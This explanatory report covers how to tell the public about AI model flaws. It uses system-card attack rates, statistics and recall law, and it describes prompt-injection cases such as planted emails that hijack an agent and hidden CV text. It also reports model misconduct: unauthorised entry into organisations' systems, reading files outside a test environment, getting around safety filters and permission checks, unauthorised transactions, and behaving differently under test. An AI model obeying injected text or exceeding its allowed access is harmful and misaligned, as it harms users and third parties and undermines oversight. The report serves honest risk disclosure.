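# Telling the public about AI model vulnerabilities without false reassurance

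## Model vulnerabilities, the people who need to know, and false reassurance

A model vulnerability is a reproducible way for an AI model, or the product around it, to do harm, whether or not anyone is trying to cause it. Most of these models are large language models, which produce text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic offer them to the public as chat assistants and as agents, which browse the web, read email and run commands on a person's behalf. Developers and outside researchers keep finding vulnerabilities in models that people already use. Developers can usually make such a flaw occur less often, but they often cannot remove it, and then someone has to tell users about a danger that remains.

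That task belongs to risk communication, a field much older than AI. *Communicating Risks and Benefits* (2011), which advisers wrote for the US Food and Drug Administration, uses the term for situations in which people need good information to make sound choices. It distinguishes risk communication from public relations by the commitment to accuracy and the avoidance of spin.

The vocabulary of AI flaws is less settled. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a common reporting system, uses "flaw" as the broadest term, for any conditions or behaviours that allow a breach of a policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. It defines "hazard" and "vulnerability" identically, as conditions that may lead to an incident, and notes only that safety engineers favour "hazard" and security professionals favour "vulnerability". An incident is an event that has already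 caused harm, loss or a breach of policy. Members of the public can easily mistake a vulnerability for an incident, or the reverse, so a notice has to make clear whether an incident has occurred.

### Two kinds of flaw

The August 2026 *Responsible Disclosure Policy* from Transluce, a nonprofit AI evaluator, divides vulnerabilities into two categories, mainly to decide how much notice developers get before publication. A "security vulnerability" is a reproducible, clearly defined weakness that is widely agreed to be undesirable, that malicious actors could exploit to do concrete harm in the near term, and that has a specific, feasible technical fix. Ordinary software holes qualify, as do the few safeguard weaknesses that are severe or broad enough, such as a universal jailbreak, which defeats a model's safeguards across many subjects. Most other problems with how a model behaves are "behavioural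 flaws", including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), deception, manipulation and damage to users' mental health.

Defining a vulnerability as a weakness with an available fix suits a policy about when to notify developers. It suits the public less well, because the best-known weakness of AI agents has no such fix. Someone deciding whether to give an agent access to their mailbox needs to know whether an attacker can exploit that weakness. For that purpose, it is better to define a security vulnerability as any weakness that an attacker can exploit to cause concrete harm, whether or not it can be fixed.

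OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a post about the company's browser agent, gives a hypothetical example of a security vulnerability. A user asks the agent to summarise the day's unread email. One message tells the agent to forward the user's tax documents to a stranger, and the agent complies. The post also describes a demonstration in which this kind of attack worked. The user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, but while doing this it read a planted email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

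A behavioural flaw can affect someone without any attack. For example, a person might show a chatbot a plan to quit work and open a café, and the chatbot might praise it warmly without mentioning the gap in the budget. Being careful with suspicious emails would not have helped.

The email attack is a prompt injection, in which an AI system wrongly follows instructions hidden in a web page, file or message it reads. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes another case, in which a recruiter uses a model to score CVs and one candidate's CV contains hidden text telling the model to approve it. He calls this form indirect because the attacker never has direct access to the AI system. In a direct injection, the user tries to override the product developer's instructions. A jailbreak is a prompt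 that gets past a model's training to refuse, so that the user obtains harmful help. Indirect injections and jailbreaks tend to hurt different people. An indirect injection can make an agent act against its own user, who can at least limit what the agent has access to. A successful jailbreak gives a willing user something to use against other people, who have no settings they can change to protect themselves.

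### Why a fix leaves something behind

Warning people about a faulty heater is much easier than warning them about a model vulnerability. The manufacturer traces the fault to a batch, and owners can check the serial number to see whether their heater belongs to it. If it does, a sound replacement solves the problem.

Identifying the affected product is harder when the product is an AI model. Longpre and colleagues point out that Anthropic's Claude comes in several families, versions and modes, and reaches people through a website, a programming interface and other companies' products. To trace a flaw, developers need to know the model, the version, how it was accessed and the location, yet most reporting systems ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to free text. Few people using an assistant inside another company's app could supply more than the name. The same flaw can also affect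 several companies' models.

When OpenAI retrained its browser agent against newly found injections in December 2025, it could replace the model for every user of the browser without anyone returning anything. But the new model still has the same kind of fault, though it occurs less often. Such retraining is a mitigation, a measure that makes a vulnerability rarer or less harmful without removing it. The vulnerability that remains is called the residual vulnerability.

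A comparison with SQL injection, an older flaw, shows why the remainder is so hard to eliminate. In an SQL injection, someone types a command into a field on a web page and the database behind the page executes it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep data and commands separate so that the database never treats one as the other. David C explains that a language model has no equivalent place to separate them. Instructions and data arrive as one stream of text, from which the model predicts the next piece. Developers can train the model to prioritise instructions from the right source, mark untrusted passages or run detectors over them, but these methods all add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks.

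Developers also cannot test every input. An agent may meet hostile text in emails, calendar invitations, shared documents or any web page, and there are endless ways to rephrase an attack that a filter already blocks. So developers train models on examples, which makes attacks less likely to succeed but does not rule them out. Success rates have fallen a lot in recent models, though not to zero. In the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 (a system card is the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and risks), Anthropic put the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 tries at 2.0%, against 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8. For a single try, the figures were 0.2% and 0.5%. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the rate within 15 tries is 8.5%, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies' figures can't be compared directly because OpenAI used a larger set of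 attacks.

Attackers change their methods. Anthropic warns that a fixed collection of known attacks can give a "false sense of security", since a model may resist all of them and still fail against a new one. Training on more known attacks does not reliably help either. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports research in which such training left agents easier to hijack.

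How long the remaining vulnerability will last is a matter of judgement. OpenAI thinks prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved, and *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) quotes a researcher from OWASP, a software security organisation, who calls it an "unresolved problem". But the attacks have plainly become harder. The software developer Simon Willison described a test in which 6,000 attempts failed to make an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 leak a secret. He still advised against relying on such resistance where an attack could do irreversible damage. The remaining vulnerability seems to be shrinking fast, but nobody can yet promise that it is gone.

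Behavioural flaws can also partly survive fixes, even without an attacker. CyberScoop reports that independent researchers and even AI companies have said hallucinations, meaning invented facts, may never be fully solved. One of OpenAI's tests gives a model a task that requires a web search when the search tool isn't working. The model fails if its final answer does not acknowledge the problem. OpenAI found that, at the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. Users of GPT-6 Astra therefore get fewer unsupported answers, but nothing in a particular answer shows whether it is supported.

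Training and detectors make an attack less likely to work, so developers can tell people how often attacks succeed. Limits on access restrict what a successful attack can do, so developers can make firmer statements. For example, an agent that works in a browser logged out of the user's bank has no open account to send money from. David C recommends that designers focus mainly on limiting access, using ordinary software outside the model to enforce the limits.

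### Who needs to know, and for what decision

The FDA guide sets three tests for an adequate message: it contains the information people need for their decision, they can access that information, and they can understand it. The information needed depends on who is making the decision.

| Audience | Decision | Most useful information |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Whether to connect an agent to email, files or payments, and how closely to check its work | What could happen to them, and what lowers the chance |
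| Businesses building on the model | Whether their task can tolerate the residual vulnerability, and what access to give the model | Affected versions, test conditions, what the mitigation leaves |
| People affected who never use it | Whether to look for damage, change passwords or contest a decision | Whether the flaw reached them, and whom to contact |
| Researchers | Whether the flaw is new, whether other models share it, what to test next | Enough detail to reproduce the finding |
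| Regulators | Whether to investigate, require changes or restrict the product | Severity, number of people exposed, what the developer knew and when |

People who never use the model are the easiest to forget, because they have no account through which the developer can contact them. Some are honest job applicants whom a recruiter's model ranked below someone with a doctored CV. Others are the three organisations described in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, whose systems a Claude model entered without authorisation during testing.

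Even within one audience, a message that includes everything may inform nobody. The FDA guide proposes a standard of materiality, which means including whatever might change the choices of a significant fraction of readers and ranking the rest below it. Its example is an operation on the carotid artery that lowers the risk of stroke. An analysis estimated that 15% of patients should decline the surgery after learning of the risk of death, 5% after learning that it can itself cause a stroke, and 0.01% after learning of the risk of broken teeth. The risks of death and stroke therefore go at the top, and the risk of broken teeth is still listed below them for the sake of openness.

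The guide also separates messages meant to change behaviour from messages meant to inform a choice. During a recall of contaminated eggs, the only message needed was not to eat them. Men with a raised result on a prostate test needed to know the risks and benefits of each treatment, because no single one was known to be best. A residual vulnerability usually calls for both kinds of message. Reviewing an agent's request for confirmation before it sends money is sensible for nearly everyone, but whether to use the agent at all depends on what the person stands to gain and lose.

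### False reassurance and needless alarm

False reassurance is a message that leaves its audience believing a risk is lower than the evidence supports. A developer can therefore reassure people falsely even if it is sincere and every sentence in the message is true. The only way to find out whether a message is falsely reassuring is to ask readers what they concluded from it.

The most obvious way to give false reassurance is to say something untrue. David C tells buyers to beware of products whose sellers claim they can "stop" prompt injection, because no known method does. Honest mistakes can also give false reassurance. Nineteen days after publishing its GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI corrected a set of health scores that had come from a misconfigured test. An error like that is falsely reassuring only if it makes the model look better than it is.

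A true statement can also imply too much. Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent recorded no successful attacks in 129 scenarios, and The Decoder, a technology news site, reported the result under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The headline includes "may", and the article gives the 2.0% figure from the broader test. But "solved" still suggests that the product itself is secure, while the tests show only that these particular attacks failed. In coding tasks, Anthropic reported that an automated attacker with 200 tries per scenario succeeded at least once in 13 of 40 scenarios when the model used its thinking mode, and in 4 of 40 with extra detectors switched on. A reader could naturally but wrongly conclude from "solved" that it was safe to let a coding agent work without restrictions.

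When a statement misleads by omission, narrowing its wording does not fix it, and the missing fact has to be added. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 states that the model did as well as or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection evaluation it reports. The next sentence discloses that the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions. A press summary that included only the first of these statements would be accurate but misleading.

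A statement that was true when published can become false reassurance if it stays up, undated, after the facts change. Newer models are not always safer. Anthropic found Claude Opus 4.8 somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several agentic settings, including against prompt injection, although additional safeguards closed the gap in practice. A business that had read about Opus 4.7, then upgraded and ran Opus 4.8 without those safeguards, would have been relying on a description of the older model. OpenAI keeps a dated change log at the top of its Astra card, but this only helps readers who return to the card.

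The opposite error is needless alarm, which leaves people believing a risk is higher than the evidence supports. Test results can easily cause it. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions at a rate of 38.0% in simulated workplaces. The testers had deliberately made the tasks treacherous, and the rate fell to 7.4% once the model had the confirmation policy that users get by default. A headline saying that AI agents misspend people's money more than a third of the time would mislead readers about ordinary use, even though the figure is real.

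Alarm of this kind keeps people from using tools that would have helped them, and it can lead them to take precautions that do not address the flaw. It also makes warnings less effective. The FDA guide cites labels telling people not to use a hair dryer while asleep, and says that people ignore such warnings or laugh at them.

Erring toward either overstating or understating the risk is therefore not a safe default, and a single figure can lead readers into both errors. If the 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra is reported without its conditions, a home user might think that one email in twelve will hijack the agent. A company whose agent reads strangers' messages all day might consider the same number small, forgetting that it covers 15 tries and that an attacker may make many more.

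## What tests and incident logs allow a developer to say

Developers' evidence about a flaw comes mainly from tests, which measure how often an attack or failure happened under conditions the testers chose, and logs, which record what people and models did with the product. Companies condense this evidence into short public claims. Four common ones can be true and still give false reassurance: "we fixed it", "attacks succeed only 1% of the time", "our testers found no way through" and "we have no evidence of misuse".

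### "We fixed it"

After changing a model, a developer can repeat a reported attack and check that it now fails. OpenAI does this on a large scale, testing GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks the company found in earlier rounds. Such a test supports the narrow statement that known attacks no longer work on this version. To learn whether the fix also covers unknown attacks, the developer has to test attacks it did not use in training. In OpenAI's tests with a fixed set of jailbreaks, half the prompts came from an automated attacker whose output the company had kept out of the training data.

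Even unfamiliar attacks may understate a model's vulnerability if they are too weak. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, ran an automated attacker against several of Anthropic's models on 40 coding tasks, with 200 tries at each. With detectors off, 2.68% of tries against Claude Opus 5 in its thinking mode succeeded. Gray Swan then trained a stronger attacker, for longer and on more varied attacks, and 90.93% of its tries against the same model succeeded. Anthropic treats this result as a stress test because the attacker had practised on the tasks in the test, which real attackers usually can't do. Even so, the 2.68% result alone would have been weak grounds for announcing a fix.

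A product can also remain vulnerable after a fix works in the model itself. When Anthropic's safety filters block a request to Claude Fable 5.1 because it seems to involve hacking, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. In the test with the stronger attacker, Opus 4.8 handled about 64% of requests, including every one where the attack succeeded. Fable 5.1 answered the other 2,826 requests and resisted the attack each time. Anthropic could have truthfully announced that its new model withstood every attack, even though 56.87% of attempts against the whole system succeeded with the detectors off.

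With behavioural flaws, it matters which model gets the fix. Anthropic discovered that some training tasks for Fable 5.1 had accidentally rewarded the model for guessing login details, and that related cheating had spread to other tasks. It removed the faulty tasks from future training runs. "We have removed the cause" would fairly describe that work, but only users of later models benefit from it.

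Companies don't promise a complete fix for prompt injection. Lang (2026) reports in *OpenAI Reveals How ChatGPT Now Fights Prompt Injection Attacks* that OpenAI thinks the problem is unlikely ever to be fully solved and now treats it like social engineering, the tricks that fraudsters use on employees. Employers train staff to spot such tricks and limit what one deceived employee can do, but they don't expect the tricks to stop. According to Lang, OpenAI acknowledged in March 2026 that sophisticated attempts succeeded about half the time before they triggered countermeasures.

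Anthropic relies on layers of defence against prompt injection. One detector inspects the text that an agent reads, and a second blocks dangerous actions, so an attack has to get past both. The second layer helps less if it misses the same attacks as the first. If each layer misses 10% of attacks, 1% get through when the misses are unrelated, and 10% get through when both layers miss the same ones. In a test where Fable 5.1 controlled a computer through its screen, two in 2,800 attack attempts succeeded whether or not the detectors that inspect incoming text were switched on.

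A notice that claims only what the evidence supports might read: "On 3 September we updated the assistant in our app. The attack reported to us no longer works in our tests. Similar attacks may still work, and the update does not cover older versions of the model."

### "Attacks succeed only 1% of the time"

A persistent attacker will try more than once. If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, all k tries fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 1%, the attacker has a 14% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 tries, 63% in 100 and 87% in 200.

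The formula assumes that every try has the same chance of success and that tries are independent. Real tests don't quite fit these assumptions. The table compares the formula with three results from Anthropic's September 2026 card and one that VentureBeat reported for the older Claude Opus 4.6. All four results are for models without injection detectors.

| Model and test | Success per try | Tries | Formula predicts | Test found |
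|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, mixed agent tasks | 0.4% | 15 | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| Fable 5, mixed agent tasks | 0.6% | 15 | 8.6% | 6.5% |
| Fable 5.1, coding, weaker attacker | 9.26% | 200 | almost 100% | 77.5% |
| Opus 4.6, screen control | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |

Putting the average success rate into the formula overstates how many tasks the attacker will break into whenever some tasks are easier than others. In Fable 5.1's coding test, the attacker broke into the weak tasks repeatedly, but nine of the 40 withstood all 200 tries.

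Adaptive attackers create the opposite error. They learn from each failure, so their later tries are more likely to succeed, and a calculation based on the first try comes out too low. Anthropic points out that real attackers also face obstacles that its tests remove, because they don't know exactly how the target is set up and repeated attempts make detection more likely. The formula is therefore useful for showing that repeated tries raise the overall chance of success, but it can't forecast what a determined person will achieve.

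Outcomes for different victims are also not independent. Anthropic notes that an attacker can send one email to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that summarises it. Suppose the attack has a 1% chance of succeeding against any one agent. If the outcomes were independent, about ten of the thousand agents would obey the email, and it would be extremely unlikely that none did. If all the agents run the same model and react alike, there is a 99% chance that nobody is harmed and a 1% chance that all thousand people are. The average is ten victims in both cases, but a company would need very different plans for each.

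The number of tasks people run also matters. Suppose, using invented figures, that people give agents 100 million tasks a month, one task in 10,000 contains an attack, and 1% of those attacks succeed. Attackers would then hijack 100 tasks a month, and someone who runs ten tasks a day would have about a one in 270 chance of having a task hijacked over a year. Users can't judge that risk from the test success rate alone, because it depends just as much on how often they meet an attack, which a laboratory test can't measure.

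A very small rate can still mean many cases. Anthropic monitored internal use of its new model and found it working around safety filters or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. In ten million responses, a rate just under 0.01% would mean almost 1,000 cases.

### The rates that companies publish

The figures below on indirect injection come from Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, both from September 2026, and from Cross (2026), *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*. Where the table gives one try, the rate is an average over many tries.

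| Model | Product tested | Attacker | Tries | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Agents for coding, tool use and screen control | 1,804 fixed attacks from public competitions | 15 | 1.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same three kinds of agent | 1,810 fixed attacks from public competitions | 15 | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (Google) | The same three kinds of agent | Same set as for Fable 5.1 | 15 | 9.2% |
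| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's internal test environments | OpenAI's automated attacker | 1 | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's tests of indirect attacks | Indirect injections | 1 | 2.87% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Coding agent, detectors on | Gray Swan's stronger automated attacker | 1 | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Screen control, detectors on | Automated attacker trained on the test tasks | 1 | 0.07% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Browser agent in Claude Cowork, all safeguards on | Professional testers' attacks, built against an older model | 10 | 0% |

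The first three rows are the closest to a fair comparison because the attack sets are almost the same size and come from the same competitions, but OpenAI's model had its safeguards on, while Anthropic's ran without its injection detectors. Google's number comes from Anthropic's card, where most of the other companies' models fall between 24% and 53%.

Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, which they describe in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) and *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), respectively. A notice about the newer models would need figures specific to them.

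The same test results can reassure or alarm readers, depending on which figures they see. OpenAI plots the share of attacks that GPT-6 Astra resists, which rose to 99.79% from 96.23% for its predecessor. That looks like a small gain, under four percentage points. The share of attacks that succeed fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a factor of about 18. An attacker with a 0.21% chance of success per attempt would still have a 19% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts.

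The type of attack also makes a large difference. Cross reports that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections but 97.13% of indirect ones. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones. Someone whose agent reads email needs the indirect figure, so a company that advertised only "99.99%" would mislead them. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* cautions anxious readers that the failure rates measure successful attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a real breach.

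Even within a single test, the choice between counting tries and counting tasks matters. With detectors on, Gray Swan's stronger attacker succeeded in 12.80% of its tries against Fable 5.1, the lowest rate of any model in that test, but it got through at least once in 36 of the 40 tasks. A developer could accurately describe the model as the most robust in the test or as broken in nine tasks out of ten. The per-task figure matters more to a business if one success would be disastrous, and the per-try figure matters more if the business can spot and block an attacker after a few tries. In the screen-control test, the choice of figure reverses the ranking. Fable 5.1 did better than Opus 5 by tries, at 0.07% against 0.18%, but worse by tasks, with two of 14 broken against one. Anthropic says the difference between their rates is too small to distinguish from chance.

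An average can hide a type of attack that always succeeds. On LivePI, a benchmark of indirect injections, Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total* lists an overall attack success rate of 10.7% against Claude Opus 4.6 and 29.6% against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. For attacks that arrived through a group chat, Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Group chat (n=15)* lists a rate of 100% against all five models, including these two. Someone planning to use one of these models in a group chat could not learn this from its overall rate.

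Rates also change when the test does. Anthropic's figure for Opus 5 within 15 tries rose from 2.0% in July to 4.8% in September. In between, the benchmark gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and the results began to include answers from fallback models. Fable 5's rate in coding rose more. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy's guide to the June system card, gives 0.41% per try, while the September card gives 9.70%. In the September test, Opus 4.8 handled 99% of the requests that received a valid response. Fallback probably doesn't explain the whole increase, because the June card put Opus 4.8 itself at only 2.09%. A company that quoted the June figure in October would be citing a test that no longer matched its product.

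A developer that reports a "1%" attack success rate needs to state the test conditions. For Fable 5.1, the evidence would support this statement: "In tests published in September 2026, an attacker using a fixed collection of attacks succeeded about 1 time in 100 when given 15 tries. On coding tasks, a stronger attacker that had practised on the test succeeded in about 13 of every 100 tries with our detectors on."

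### "Our testers found no way through"

A model can pass every trial in a test and still have a failure rate above zero. If the true rate is p, then n independent trials all come out clean with probability (1 − p)^n. That probability is 5% when p is roughly 3/n, and at any higher rate a clean run would happen less than one time in 20. Statisticians call this shortcut for the usual 95% confidence limit the rule of three. So 100 clean trials are compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, and 1,000 with up to about 0.3%.

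In Anthropic's browser test, no attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded with all safeguards on, across 110 scenarios with ten tries each. The upper limit on the attack success rate depends on what counts as a trial. If each of the 1,100 tries counts separately, the limit is about 0.27%, or 2,700 successes in a million attacks. But tries at the same scenario have a lot in common, so it is safer to count the 110 scenarios, which gives a limit of about 2.7%.

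Small tests can show danger much more easily than safety. Attacks succeeded in all 15 group-chat cases on LivePI, which is enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the true success rate is above 80%. If all 15 attacks had failed, the true rate could still have been as high as 18% at the same confidence level.

The rule also assumes that future attacks will resemble the test attacks. Anthropic's testers built the browser attacks against the older Opus 4.7 and then reused them on newer models. Someone attacking the current product will keep whatever works against it, so a sample of older attacks can't put a limit on how often that attacker will succeed. This is the most serious weakness of the claim, and a larger sample does not fix it.

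Human testers can improvise, but they have little time compared with the public. One firm, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to help with hacking and sent over 6,500 requests. It never got a working exploit, meaning code that takes advantage of a software flaw, from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions it got one by also using a less capable model, which supplied the critical steps. If 1,000 people each spent an hour on the same problem after release, they would spend more than 13 times as many hours on it as the firm did.

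The summary of such a test often contains a technical term that narrows the claim. Anthropic writes that it has found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1, which it defines as one that is easy to find, easy to turn into an attack, works across many tasks and gives the attacker a large gain in ability. The statement does not rule out less severe jailbreaks, and Anthropic says it does not expect its filters to be perfect. A headline reading "no jailbreaks found" would omit both the severity threshold and the caveat about the filters.

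Tests of behavioural flaws are also hard to interpret because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an audit in which Anthropic's researchers examined the internal workings of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the audit transcripts, they found signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction. Until somebody measures that effect, a test that finds no flaw mainly shows how the model behaves when it may suspect it is being tested.

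OpenAI planted forbidden shortcuts in very difficult hacking exercises. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked them 55.4% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI says in its card that this result does not show that Astra would respect every limit in real use. Six days after publication, OpenAI expanded its account of the limitations to make the same point about its alignment tests generally.

Trajectory Labs' work would support this wording: "Outside testers spent about 74 hours trying to get hacking help from this model. They got no working exploits from it alone, but got four by adding a second model. Other people may find weaknesses that these testers missed."

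### "We have no evidence of misuse"

The value of the statement "we found no evidence of misuse" depends on how hard the company looked and how much it could have seen. Bayes' rule, which shows how to revise a probability in light of new evidence, can put a number on this. Suppose there is a 20% chance that someone has misused a flaw, and that a search of the logs would catch such misuse half the time. Out of 100 such flaws, people would have misused 20, and the search would catch ten of those. It would find nothing for the other ten or for the 80 that nobody misused. Ten of the 90 clean searches, or about 11%, would therefore have missed real misuse.

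Suppose there is a 20% chance that a vulnerability has been misused, and a search would catch misuse half the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls to (0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8), or about 11%. The search is worth doing, but its result is far from an all-clear. A search that would catch 90% of misuse would lower the chance to about 2%, and one that would catch 10% would lower it only to about 18%. If nobody searches, the chance stays at 20%, but the company can still truthfully say that it has no evidence of misuse.

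Both inputs are estimates. The developer has to judge the 20% from how long the flaw was open, how many people knew of it and how useful it was to them. The catch rate is easier to estimate, because the developer can plant known examples in its logs and count how many the search finds. The calculation also assumes that the search raises no false alarms.

Adaptive attackers also make the catch rate less reliable. Someone who knows what a company looks for will avoid it, so the search works worst against the most skilled people. If the planted examples imitate clumsy misuse, they will make the search look better than it is. Successful prompt injections are also hard to recognise in a log. As Anthropic describes it, a hijacked agent forwards private messages as though its user had asked for that, so the log can look like a record of the agent carrying out a normal request.

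A search that finds no misuse is much better evidence against widespread misuse than against a single case. If an attacker had misused the flaw ten times, and the search had an independent 50% chance of catching each attempt, it would miss all ten only about one time in 1,000. But if the attacker's method hides every attempt equally well, ten attempts are no easier to find than one.

Evidence can go unread for a long time. Anthropic's test transcripts already included records of Claude's unauthorised entry into three organisations' systems, but the company began its large review only after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident in July 2026. In a separate case, an outside partner caught Fable 5.1 reading files outside its test environment, then found that the earlier Fable 5 had used the same weakness. Before these searches, a developer could truthfully have said "we have no evidence" in either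 case.

Readers can judge a search that found nothing only if the company describes how it searched. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic found no evidence of dangerous circumvention in "a wider review of recent usage", but the article omits how far back the review went and what share of such cases it would have caught. EU rules on consumer recalls are stricter and forbid notices from reassuring owners that no accidents have been reported.

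A developer that had tested its log search on planted examples could write: "We searched our logs from 1 June to 15 July for signs of this attack and found none. The same search found 10 of 20 test cases we had planted. We would probably have noticed widespread misuse, but we cannot rule out isolated cases or attackers who knew how to avoid our checks."

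## What product recall research shows about wording and response

Manufacturers of heaters, toys and cars have long had to tell owners about dangerous faults. They do this with recall notices, which also explain what owners should do. Companies often soften these notices with phrases similar to "we have no evidence of misuse". EU and US law restrict such phrases, and researchers have tested some of the assumptions behind the restrictions.

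### Rules against soothing language

Article 36 of the European Union's general product safety law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/988* (2023), sets out what a written recall notice must contain. The headline must read "Product safety recall". The notice must describe the hazard clearly and avoid anything that may make the risk seem lower, such as the words "voluntary", "precautionary" and "discretionary", the phrases "in rare situations" and "in specific situations", and any statement that no accidents have been reported. The company must also tell owners to stop using the product immediately.

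The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/1435* (2024) sets out a standard template for recall notices, which has applied since 13 December 2024. Ireland's consumer regulator, the CCPC, publishes a copy as *Product Safety Recall* (2024). The template repeats the ban on soothing expressions but relaxes the instruction to stop using the product. The company may describe a temporary safe way to use it, if there is one, provided the notice states the conditions. The template also mentions that owners might need to install a software update.

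These wording rules cover recalls, which the regulation defines as measures to get a product back from consumers. Article 35 also covers "safety warnings", which give people information they need to use a product safely. Companies must send both directly to every affected customer they can identify, using the contact details they already hold. But Article 36's list of banned expressions doesn't apply to safety warnings. A notice about an AI flaw that people will have to live with resembles a safety warning more than a recall, so the list is not an obvious model for it.

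NHTSA, the US federal road safety agency, sets rules for car recall letters in *Defect and Noncompliance Notification*. Section 577.8, reproduced in FindLaw's *§ 49.577.8 Disclaimers* (2025), forbids a letter from stating or implying that there is no defect, that the defect has nothing to do with safety, or that the owner's vehicle doesn't have it.

Other sections allow for facts that show the danger is limited. A manufacturer may add that some of the vehicles may not have the defect. It must describe any conditions that can cause the malfunction and any warning a driver might notice before a crash. An American letter could therefore explain that a hose fails only in severe cold. A European notice might have to leave that out because it refers to "specific situations", unless the manufacturer presented it as an instruction for temporary safe use.

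The closest legal parallel to disclosing an unfixed model flaw is the American duty to send an interim notice about a defect that has no remedy yet. A car manufacturer must notify owners within 60 days of filing its defect report with NHTSA, even if no repair is ready. It must then write again within a reasonable time after a repair becomes available. The first letter has to include any precautions that make the malfunction less likely in the meantime. NHTSA can order the manufacturer to notify owners by a particular date. In deciding this, it may consider how severe the risk is, how long the repair will take and whether owners can protect themselves.

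The American rules also let NHTSA require a provisional letter to owners while a manufacturer is fighting a recall order in court, so owners learn about the possible danger before a judge rules. The letter explains the agency's evidence and then the manufacturer's.

### What the word "voluntary" does to readers

The most direct test of a banned word was part of an online experiment with 3,024 people, reported in *Insights into product recall effectiveness* (2020), a research paper from BEIS, then the UK's business department. Participants read two sentences from a fictional letter recalling an electric heater that could give small shocks. Some read about a "voluntary, Class II recall", while the rest read the same sentences without "voluntary".

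People rated continued use of the heater as less dangerous if they had seen the word, by between 0.04 and 0.18 points on a five-point scale. Those who saw it were also slightly less likely to agree that the company had been required to write to them. But the word made no detectable difference to whether people thought they had to return or dispose of the heater.

The word "voluntary" reassures people, but only a little. The published statistics imply that readers who saw it rated the danger about 0.12 standard deviations lower than readers who did not. If we picked one reader at random from each group, the one who had not seen the word would give the higher danger rating about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if the word had no effect.

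In earlier focus groups, which Australia's consumer regulator reported in 2010, people took "voluntary recall" to mean that returning the product was up to them. The British experiment did not replicate this. BEIS suggests that the difference may come from the countries or from the methods, since people in a focus group tend to look for agreement and a fringe view can become the whole group's view.

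Both findings could be right, because an average can hide a small number of confused readers. If 5% of readers misunderstood "voluntary" and each lowered their answer by two points, the average would fall by only 0.1. The British answers about having to act differed slightly in that direction, but by too little to rule out chance. The Australian groups probably found a real but uncommon misreading.

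In another part of the experiment, each participant read one of four versions of a recall notice for a washer-dryer. People who read a version with the instructions in bullet points under the heading "What you should do" said they would respond sooner than those who read the plain version, although the text was almost identical. A version with a picture of the danger caused more distress but didn't make people more likely to say they would respond. A version that began by telling readers the company strongly believed they might be affected did no measurably better than the plain one.

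The evidence for the bullet points is modest, but they are easy to add, so it is enough to recommend them. The evidence is only about intentions, however, and the four versions did not differ in how likely people said they were to respond at all, or in how many asked to see more information.

### The EU experiment

The EU adopted its list of banned expressions after consultants recommended such a ban in the European Commission's *Behavioural study on strategies to improve the effectiveness of product recalls* (2021). The study included an online experiment with 10,013 people in ten countries. While participants answered questions about a product they hypothetically owned, such as a washing machine or an office chair, an email pop-up or a general banner advertisement alerted them to a recall. People who clicked saw the full notice, and those who continued could return the product, dispose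 of it or keep it. The researchers varied the channel, the content and layout of the notice, and the effort needed to return the product.

The channel made a large difference. Of the people who received the direct message, 25% clicked on it, compared with 17% for the banner. Among those who clicked, 72% acted on the direct notice and 31% on the general one. Multiplying the two rates gives about 18 people in 100 for direct contact and about five in 100 for the banner. The second stage included only people who had clicked, so the two groups may have differed in more than the notice they saw. Still, the direct notice did better at that stage in every country and for every product.

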